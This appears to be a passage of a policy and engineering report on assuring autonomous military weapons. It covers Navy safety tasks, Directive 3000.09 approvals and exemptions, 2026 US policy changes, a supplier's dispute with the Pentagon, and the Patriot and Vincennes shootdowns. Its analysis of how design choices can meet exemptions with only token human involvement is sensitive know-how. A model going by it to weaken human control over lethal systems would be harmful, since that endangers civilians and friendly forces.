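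Developers can also limit where and when a function may act. For example, they could let a robot open its package only within 20 metres of an agreed address and only between two and three in the afternoon. These limits reduce the number of strangers the recogniser could mistake for the recipient, although they don't improve the recogniser itself.

Nagy explains why such limits matter even for a function that has done well in tests. Developers can train it on known facts, assumed variations and cases with missing inputs, but not for surprises, which he says people should always expect in war. He warns that unanticipated inputs can make deep neural networks fail radically.

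For weapons, some limits replace an operator's decision at the moment of firing. Under one of the 36 precepts in the Department of Defense guide, a weapon should fire only with human consent, or with a control entity's consent under criteria that an operator has set or verified in advance. Another precept restricts autonomous engagement to targets that an authorised person has predefined. The guide therefore allows software to give the final consent. The operator may have made the judgement hours earlier and may not know who has entered the area since. The precepts are recommendations, but programmes should document any departure and the engineering reason for it, and the official who accepts the added risk should review the departure.

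Another option is to specify what the system must never do. Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, call these statements negative requirements. Their Naval Postgraduate School thesis is about underwater vehicles, which often travel beyond reliable contact with an operator. A vehicle with an ordinary requirement to survey a harbour within six hours might also have a negative requirement never to surface in the shipping lane.

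Fasano and Silva want engineers to derive negative requirements from hazards and policy, trace each one to a part of the design, and test it in scenarios. A separate component, which they call a "sidecar", would enforce these limits whatever the mission software proposed. Developers could then retrain the mission software without changing the limits, and would test each new version against them. The idea is attractive, particularly for software that changes every few months, but the thesis is conceptual, and Fasano and Silva tested no vehicle and measured no improvement.

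The measurement problem also applies here. Everybody wants the requirement "never give the package to a stranger", but the sidecar could enforce it only with its own recogniser. An engineer could instead write "never open the package without a valid code" or "never open it more than 20 metres from the agreed address". Ordinary software can enforce both, though they would not stop a stranger at the right address with a stolen code. The justification should mention this remaining risk.

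### How well the method works

The evidence for the tasks is thin. They were developed on an invented system, though its technology was modelled on real naval research. In 2021 Nagy and Sivapragasam had finished analysing the system's learned functions but were still implementing them. By the following year Nagy could report working software, including a simulation that generated training data. This exercise shows that engineers can apply the questions to a detailed design, but it can't establish whether the answers make weapons safer. Neither paper reports a measured reduction in accidents.

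Serious accidents are rare, so direct evidence of whether the tasks prevent them might take many years to collect. Researchers could learn something sooner by planting flaws in several designs, giving the tasks to half the review teams, and comparing how many flaws each group finds.

The tasks also set no pass mark for justifying autonomy, though they come closer to one for training data. In the fifth task, developers rank the features of an input by their importance in operation, such as a nose in a picture of a face, and compare this with how often each feature appears in the training set to get a score out of ten. The Nagy paper gives an example that scores 8.3 and suggests that anything above 5, or even 7.5, might be a reasonable expectation. There is no such scale for autonomy, so a developer could complete the task by writing that an operator would be too slow, without giving any times.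 The questions about outside reviewers have the same weakness, since developers can answer them with "no, because we lack the money".

There is also no minimum success rate for a function that acts alone. A slide from NAVAIR (2021), the Navy's air systems command, refers to a likelihood that the machine "will be successful most of the time". That may be enough for sorting video, but a robot would be dangerous if it gave its package to the right person only most of the time.

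Much therefore depends on who reads the justification. In their list of stakeholders, Nagy and Sivapragasam describe the programme manager as under pressure to meet a military requirement and willing to accept safety risk, and the service member who will use the weapon as someone who assumes the AI is safe. Neither is well placed to reject a weak argument. The Navy's weapons safety review board is better placed, but it too would have to decide for itself what counts as good enough.

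A developer can make that decision easier by giving reasons that someone could dispute. A reviewer can do little with "No operator could react in time." If the developer instead writes "The robot falls in 0.7 seconds, and trained operators took 1.5 seconds to respond in our trials," the reviewer can check both figures and may ask why the robot can't fall more slowly. Even a vague justification has some value, though, because it commits the team to a reason that others can challenge when the test results arrive.

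### What has happened to the tasks since 2022

The Navy does not appear to have made the tasks compulsory in any public document, but they have spread. Green, who works at the Navy's surface warfare centre in Dahlgren, summarised them in his 2023 talk to defence engineers. He also listed a longer report on them by Nagy, which NOSSA sponsored in March 2022.

The Pentagon has adopted similar language. *Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes an introductory course at the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the people who buy military equipment. One lesson teaches safety engineers to identify evidence that a team has completed its "AI Level of Rigor (LOR) tasks". The description doesn't credit Nagy, so the course may use his tasks, a version of them or another set.

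*Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024), which Nagy co-wrote, combines the tasks with AMLAS, a method for building structured safety arguments about learned functions. The combination is meant to help commanders decide whether to use a function in a particular place. A commander would ask whether the surroundings resemble the training data, whether the developers did enough of the tasks, and whether any weak work undermines the safety argument. This addresses a gap in the original scheme, in which developers justify the autonomy long before anyone knows where the function will operate.

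Official guidance on testing has also improved. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice on testing AI and the systems that contain it. Progress on limits to behaviour has been slower. Fasano and Silva wrote in June 2026 that the Pentagon's processes for buying and verifying equipment still had no structured way to develop, manage and test statements of what an autonomous system must never do.

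## US Directive 3000.09: getting an autonomous weapon approved

Under Directive 3000.09, a team that has completed every safety task may still need approval to develop its weapon. If the weapon can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, three senior Pentagon officials may have to approve it before formal development, and three must then approve it again before troops receive it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text dates from January 2023.

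The directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to hit. Developers must also follow the safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. They therefore have two reasons to consider adding an operator, who may reduce the analysis a function needs under the standard and may remove the need for senior approval under the directive.

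### Which weapons need senior approval

Only two functions, selecting targets and engaging them, affect a weapon's class under the directive. A drone can take off, avoid hills and fly home by itself without needing approval from senior officials. If it also selects and engages targets by itself, the Department of Defense requires that approval unless one of four exemptions applies.

| Exempt weapon | Main conditions | Example |
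|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | An operator selects the targets, and the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously | A missile that homes in on a tank the operator picked |
| Supervised defence of a base or crewed platform | An operator can break off an engagement in time; the targets are equipment; the attack is urgent or comes in overwhelming numbers | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles |
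| Supervised defence of an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | An operator can break off an engagement in time; the targets are equipment; the vehicle is deployed on operations | A gun that protects a robot boat |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon | The targets are equipment, and the weapon follows the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons | A jammer that picks which drones' radio links to disrupt |

Of these examples, only the jammer could work without an operator to select targets or supervise it. The two defensive exemptions cover "materiel" targets, so a gun that picks out individual soldiers does not qualify. But a crewed aircraft is materiel on an ordinary reading, so an exempt defensive weapon could still kill a pilot by mistake.

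Some weapons fall outside the directive altogether, including mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and cyber weapons.

Developers also have some freedom because the first approval is needed only before formal development. In the largest programmes, this stage begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work, and in others it begins after a preliminary design review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. A laboratory can therefore build an autonomous prototype and fly it in experiments before senior officials see the design. By then the team may have designed the software and radio for a drone that works alone, which would make it harder to add an operator.

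A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier review no longer covers them. The directive has no test for how much retraining of a neural network would count as such a change.

### How the exemptions shape a design

Suppose a company is designing a drone that circles over enemy territory and dives on air-defence radars. In the first design, the drone searches an area and attacks any radar of a particular model. No operator selects the individual radars, and a model of radar is too general to be a "specific target group". The drone is therefore an autonomous weapon system and needs both approvals.

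The company could give an operator a button to call off each dive. This would make the drone safer if the button worked in time, but the drone would still need approval. Supervised weapons are exempt only if they are defensive, and this drone is used to attack.

The company could instead make the drone show each radar to the operator and wait for a decision. The drone would then be a semi-autonomous weapon system and need neither approval. The software could still find the radars, rank them and guide the dive, as long as the operator decided which ones to attack.

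A customer might ask for both versions, with a setting to switch between them. The drone would then need approval, because the directive requires a review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one. The company would have to drop the autonomous mode to avoid the review.

It is less clear how firmly a weapon must be limited to use with an operator to qualify for the exemption. The exemption depends on how people *intend* the weapon to function, so a drone whose software could choose its own targets might still qualify if the force meant to use it only with an operator. Commanders need specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. Because that rule relies on people following it in wartime, a cautious buyer would also ask for a technical lock on the autonomous mode.

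A design change can affect the approvals and the software control category (SCC) differently, as in the radar drone example.

| Change to the first design | Are senior approvals still needed? | SCC of the attack function |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects each radar before launch, but nobody can recall the drone | No | Stays at 1 |
| An operator on the loop can stop each dive in time, by means independent of the software | Yes | Can move to 2 |
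| A separate computer must confirm each attack, with enough other independent safeguards | Yes | Can move to 3 |
| An operator selects each radar and confirms the dive using a separate sensor, with enough other independent safeguards | No | Can move to 3 |

The separate computer does not remove the need for approvals, because the directive defines an operator as a person. An operator who picks the target radar before launch does remove that need but cannot prevent an accident after launch, as with a fire-and-forget missile. A justification that claims credit for an operator should specify whether the credit applies to the approvals, the SCC or both.

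The exemptions therefore give developers a procedural reason to keep a person involved in the decision, which is probably good for safety overall. They could also encourage a token step, in which the operator sees a box on a screen and presses "accept". The directive offers some protection against this by requiring semi-autonomous weapons to have displays that trained operators can readily understand and that show which actions the operator performs and which the system does. But it sets no minimum time for the operator's decision and does not require the operator to have evidence from outside the software.

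The Pentagon's acquisition chief must ensure that the department's guidance requires programmes to document any exemption, ideally before formal development and again before fielding. This document would be a good place to describe what the operator will see, how long they will have to act, and what happens if they do nothing.

### What the officials verify

Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group supports the reviewers and can advise the armed services on whether a weapon needs review. Its members include lawyers, testers and AI specialists.

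| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Time and place | The system will finish its attacks within limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
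| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that the team can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
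| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training, understand the system's limits, and can switch its functions on and off |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The list of requirements for fielding has no separate item for limits on when and where a weapon operates, although these limits may matter most for a weapon that acts alone. Reviewers can still consider them when they review the testing, because the directive's general policy requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons stay within such limits.

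The company might propose that the radar drone search a 20-kilometre square for 40 minutes and then crash in an empty area. The reviewers could ask what happens if the drone loses satellite navigation and can no longer determine whether it is inside the square. Under the directive, it would have to break off the attack or get more input from an operator. If the enemy were also jamming its radio, it could not reach an operator and would have to break off.

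The directive's definition of failure includes software faults, but also human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. This partly makes up for the lack of any entry for operator performance in the safety standard's matrix. If operators routinely misunderstand a drone, that counts as a failure under the directive even if the code works as written.

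### What counts as evidence

A weapon exempt from review by senior officials must still be tested. The directive requires rigorous, realistic testing of both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. The directive specifies what reviewers need evidence about, and the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems offers advice on methods.

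Some testing continues after the weapon's first operational trials. Whenever developers change the software, they have to check that critical safety features still work. The testers also examine the weapon's operating states, such as "search", "track" and "attack", and a matrix showing how it can move between them. If an update lets the weapon go directly from searching to attacking, they may have to repeat the operational tests for the whole weapon.

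This method suits ordinary code better than a neural network. Suppose the company retrains the recogniser because it has been missing radars under camouflage nets. The matrix would look the same, because the drone still has the same states and the same permitted moves between them, but the drone may now mistake a covered lorry for a radar and start an attack. The testers would catch the error only by running the new network on lorries as well as radars.

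The requirement for rapid reprogramming makes this harder. A team should be able to correct a dangerous mistake in days, but a hurried correction may introduce another. A team that promises quick retraining should therefore promise equally quick retesting, on a fixed set of difficult images that no developer uses for training.

Like the Navy tasks, the directive sets no pass mark. The research chief oversees priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none. "Minimising" failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, so the officials must decide what is acceptable.

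Military AI programmes may not always follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials told the auditors that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that anyone has broken the directive. It suggests that reviewers should ask to see the monitoring plan and find out who will pay for it. The Pentagon office that helps with education on the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February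 2026.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior approvals. The waiver does not cover the directive's rules on testing or human judgment.

### Human judgment without an operator in the loop

The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each attack, as many readers assume. The directive also has an approval process for autonomous weapon systems, which would make little sense if its general policy already forbade them. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

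The wording also refers to commanders, who may be far from the weapon and decide hours before it fires. For formal development, the officials consider judgment in the "planning and employment processes". A commander who sends the radar drone to a stretch of empty desert for 40 minutes against one model of radar has exercised judgment about where, when and against what to use force. Whether that level of judgment is appropriate depends on the circumstances. The same settings over a town would leave many more decisions to the recogniser, and the officials could reasonably insist on an operator there.

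This flexibility is useful because a rule requiring approval of every shot would also cover a ship's defences against a salvo of missiles. But the word "appropriate" gives a reviewer little to enforce. Two officials could agree on every fact about a drone and still disagree about whether it passes.

A commander's judgment before launch is also limited by the commander's knowledge of what the weapon will do. The commander can look up a conventional shell's range and blast in tables, but a learned recogniser's test results may not hold in the place where the drone is going. If the commander is wrong about what the drone will treat as a radar, the decision to launch it is partly a guess. The training, monitoring and testing requirements are therefore essential to the claim that a human has exercised judgment.

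### The changes of 2026

The first change of 2026 came in April, when the Pentagon approved the revised publication on how the armed forces choose targets. The publication foresees AI initiating actions "with human monitoring". *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the Straits Times' version of the Bloomberg report on the publication, adds that the document is unclassified but the Pentagon has not released it. A new chapter on the future forecasts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The chapter also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

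The publication is targeting doctrine, so it does not change the approval requirements. A weapon that attacked targets its software had selected while a person only watched would still need senior approval unless it was exempt. In the future the doctrine describes, more weapons would therefore need that approval, unless the Pentagon changes the rule.

In June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered it to review the directive every year. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the update must respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's general policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator on the loop could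 meet that definition, and perhaps so could a team that corrects the software after a bad attack. The memorandum does not repeat the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, but it does not require the Pentagon to remove it.

The deadline passed in September. Officials were still revising the directive late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of a Washington Post report. The Pentagon had apparently not published a replacement by early December 2026. It may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but developers outside the government can work only from the 2023 text. They would be wise to record the reasons for each function's autonomy in enough detail to reuse them if the exemptions change.

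Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September that makes a narrower set of changes, meant to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that under the memorandum, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials can give interim approval if tests indicate low or manageable risk.

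Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it removes references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser instead. None of the edits she lists affects the reuse of safety reviews. Officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use a counter-drone weapon as a "risk of inaction".

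Many counter-drone weapons that protect bases would already be exempt from senior approval if an operator supervises them, so the ordinary safety and legal reviews matter more for these weapons. Reusing earlier reviews makes sense for a gun whose behaviour depends on ordinary code. For a learned recogniser, it is harder to decide what counts as a material change. A network that reliably tells drones from birds at a desert base may do worse at a coastal base with many gulls, even though the system and its purpose are the same. The directive's list of changes that can require a new review (algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and countermeasures) would be a good test to use here.

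The pressure for speed is likely to continue. Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that its planners want it to have the authority to buy equipment. The directive requires the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command to submit weapons for approval, so a new edition may have to add the new command to that list.

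### Judgment before launch or control during the attack

The administration argues that AI will protect troops, make attacks more precise and keep the United States ahead of its rivals. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum emphasises that commanders remain accountable at every level. On this view, an officer accountable for the decision is a better safeguard than a fixed rule about who fires the weapon.

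Supporters of a stricter rule want it to require human control explicitly. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and many campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Washington Post that weak rules would mean more harm to civilians and less accountability. Surrendering soldiers are a difficult case for any weapon that acts alone, because they may surrender after the commander has set the drone's limits. The Red Cross worries that the software cannot tell them from soldiers who are still fighting. A human operator watching the video could notice a white flag if the picture is good enough and there is time to act on it.

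Others think that limits set before launch can provide enough human control. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, came close to this position when he told a conference that he could see AI determining what to hit in future. He added that humans must have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". The argument is strongest for a short attack in a small area that contains only military equipment. A commander who studies an area for a day may also judge better than an operator who has two seconds to approve a blurred image. But the argument depends on the area staying as the commander expected, and civilians have plenty of time to arrive if a drone searches for hours.

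The main disagreement is therefore over what can change between launch and attack, and whether the software would recognise the change. A developer can address this with evidence. For the radar drone, the company could measure how often vehicles enter a typical search area in 40 minutes, and how often the recogniser mistakes them for radars. An operator may add little if these rates are low, but if they are high, a shorter search or an operator may help.

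Governments have not settled the matter for developers. At September's UN talks in Geneva, American and Russian negotiators secured the removal of a rule that a person must check targets identified by AI before an attack, according to Adevărul. The draft also lost a requirement that such weapons work predictably. The American position on predictability is slightly odd, since the Pentagon's own directive requires weapons to "function as anticipated". The directive has never required a person to check every target, however. According to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, 128 countries agreed in November that they would "elaborate" rules by 2028, although nearly 100 had wanted binding rules quickly. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument.

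Congress is also divided. In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported concern among congressional Democrats that the administration wanted to undermine safety protocols and human input. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved draft rules for autonomous weapons, while the House version mostly instructs the Pentagon to update its directive.

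### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set the limit by contract. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth answered that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Trump then tried to bar federal agencies from using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Hegseth moved to have the company classed as a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, and Anthropic sued.

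One argument for a contractual limit is that it would survive a change of policy. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and the deputy secretary can waive its approvals, without asking any supplier. The opposing argument is that a private company should not be able to restrict lawful operations, least of all during a war. The June memorandum adopts the second argument as policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

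The directive has no class called "fully autonomous weapon", so a contract that used the phrase would have to define it. A supplier might use it only for weapons that nobody can stop after launch, or also for a ship's gun with a sailor ready to override it.

Contracts with limits of this kind seem possible. OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the Pentagon do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How much that rules out depends on what the contracts mean by "direct". The ban might not cover a language model that ranks targets for an operator, even if the operator always approves the top-ranked target.

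## Patriot in 2003: is there time for an operator to decide?

The oldest argument for letting a weapon act alone comes from missile defence. An incoming missile may arrive before a person can judge what it is, so a defence that waits for approval may fire too late. A missile that gets through can kill many people. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a ballistic missile, killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) attributes the failure to a timing error in the software. A faster operator would not have helped, but deaths like these explain why commanders want a defence that reacts at once.

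The US Army accepted the argument early. Safeguard, which it deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. Once an officer gave permission to start, the computer mostly ran the battle. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers this reasonable because Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war. He is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. One of the contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard's. But Patriot fights lower in the atmosphere, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft.

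### Calculating the decision window

A developer who claims that no operator could react in time can support the claim with a calculation. The decision window is the time left for a human decision once sensing, computing and the weapon's flight time are subtracted:

T = (R<sub>d</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)/v − t<sub>f</sub> − t<sub>m</sub>

Here R<sub>d</sub> is the range at which the radar detects the threat, R<sub>i</sub> is the range at which the interceptor must hit it, and v is the threat's speed. The interceptor's flight time is t<sub>f</sub>, and the machine's processing time is t<sub>m</sub>.

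Suppose a missile flies straight at a base at 600 metres per second, and the defenders must hit it at least 2 kilometres away. The interceptor takes 3 seconds to reach that distance, and the computer takes 5 seconds to process the track.

| Detection range | Time until the missile is 2 km away | Flight and processing time | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 30 s | 8 s | 22 s |
| 8 km | 10 s | 8 s | 2 s |

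An operator with 22 seconds might check a second sensor or call headquarters, but one with 2 seconds could do little more than press a button.

By the same formula, if the radar first detects this missile at less than 6.8 kilometres, the window is negative and even a function that acts alone will fire too late. If trained operators need 10 seconds, they have enough time whenever the radar detects the missile at 12.8 kilometres or more. So removing the operator helps only if the radar first detects the missile between those two distances. A developer should show how often that is likely to happen.

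If four missiles arrive together at the longer range, an operator who judges them one by one has only 5.5 seconds for each. Hawley accepts that such a "saturation attack" can justify a high level of automation, because operators who insist on controlling every shot could be overwhelmed.

### A Tornado and an F/A-18

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator on the loop, in which it fires unless someone stops it.

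During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries had orders to defend against ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no general role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. None caused damage or deaths. But the batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

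The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that as the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to launch. They launched, and both airmen died.

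The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It also found several reasons why the display was wrong and the crew could not tell:

- The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending Tornado could meet them.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and its crew did not know.
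- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. These would have helped only if the fault had spared that mode.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace.

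The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor. The phrase refers to the battery working apart from its headquarters, not to the software's level of autonomy. The summary does not name the firing mode. It describes the crew as launching the missile, while the Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic".

By the formula, an operator had time to decide, because a minute is nearly three times the longer window in the example above. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had no reason to wait, because everything they could see was consistent with the symbol.

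After this loss, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

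The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement may have added little evidence that it was one. Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft, so a second battery was not an independent check on the first.

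The investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and a case of hindsight bias, but he gives no figure for how much time the director had.

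The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This put a person in the loop, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to request approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. In his view, the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the batteries had to stop. If an operator cannot decide in the time available, requiring their approval protects friendly aircraft but leaves the system unable to stop missiles.

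### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Ministry of Defence reports that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on recognising false alarms. Hawley traces the crews' trust in the system to decisions the Army made over two decades.

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Hawley took part in studies suggesting that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The rules for engagement were "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. But ballistic missiles move too fast for an operator to control every step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army regarded the results as a triumph, although others disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. Hawley also heard of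 several near misses with friendly aircraft.

Success made the Army complacent, and it assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training, much of it rote drills. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that trouble was likely. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

The work itself also made errors likely. An operator on the loop may watch a screen for hours while nothing happens, then have a minute to work out what is going on. The general in charge of air defence training described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators also lose practice at making decisions themselves, and long periods without a fault encourage them to skip checks. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept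 a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

Misplaced trust was especially dangerous because there were so many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot had misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. A crew might correctly believe that the system was almost always right about aircraft and still be wrong to trust a particular alarm. The Defense Science Board similarly noted that, with up to 60 batteries in the field, even very unlikely failures could kill friendly aircrews.

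The board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army has since added more oversight of firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But he wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers moved to other jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests.

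Patriot classified targets using rules that engineers had programmed, not machine learning. The rules relied on criteria such as flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply, so the inquiry could identify which criteria were too broad. With a neural network, investigators would have had no such list, but the operators would have faced much the same problems, because they were reacting to a symbol and had little other evidence, whichever method had produced the symbol.

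### USS Vincennes: an operator with mostly correct data

An earlier accident shows that the person deciding can make the error. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Ding reports that the decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

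The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing. The crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The official investigation and congressional hearings blamed human error, including stress. One theory was that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously fitted the evidence to that expectation.

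Ding argues that the design of Aegis made the error more likely. The display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To work that out, an operator had to subtract readings taken at different times, either mentally, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of the rate of change. Some of the crew may have mistaken the decreasing distance to the airliner for a decreasing altitude.

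Aegis may also have had a fault in how it managed tracks. According to one reconstruction, it automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Operators who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. This is not certain, but it would explain why several of them reported that the airliner was descending. An alert when a track number changed would have been a simple precaution.

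The Vincennes crew had more time and better data than the Patriot crew, and a person made the decision, but they still shot down an airliner. A developer who adds an operator therefore has to show that the operator can find the decisive fact on the display and interpret it correctly under stress. For Vincennes, that fact was whether the airliner was climbing. Ding also blames the way the military buys software, since operators often see a system only when it is too late to change the design. That seems to explain why the display had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, though better displays would not have made the crew less afraid of an attack.

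### A statutory minimum of five seconds

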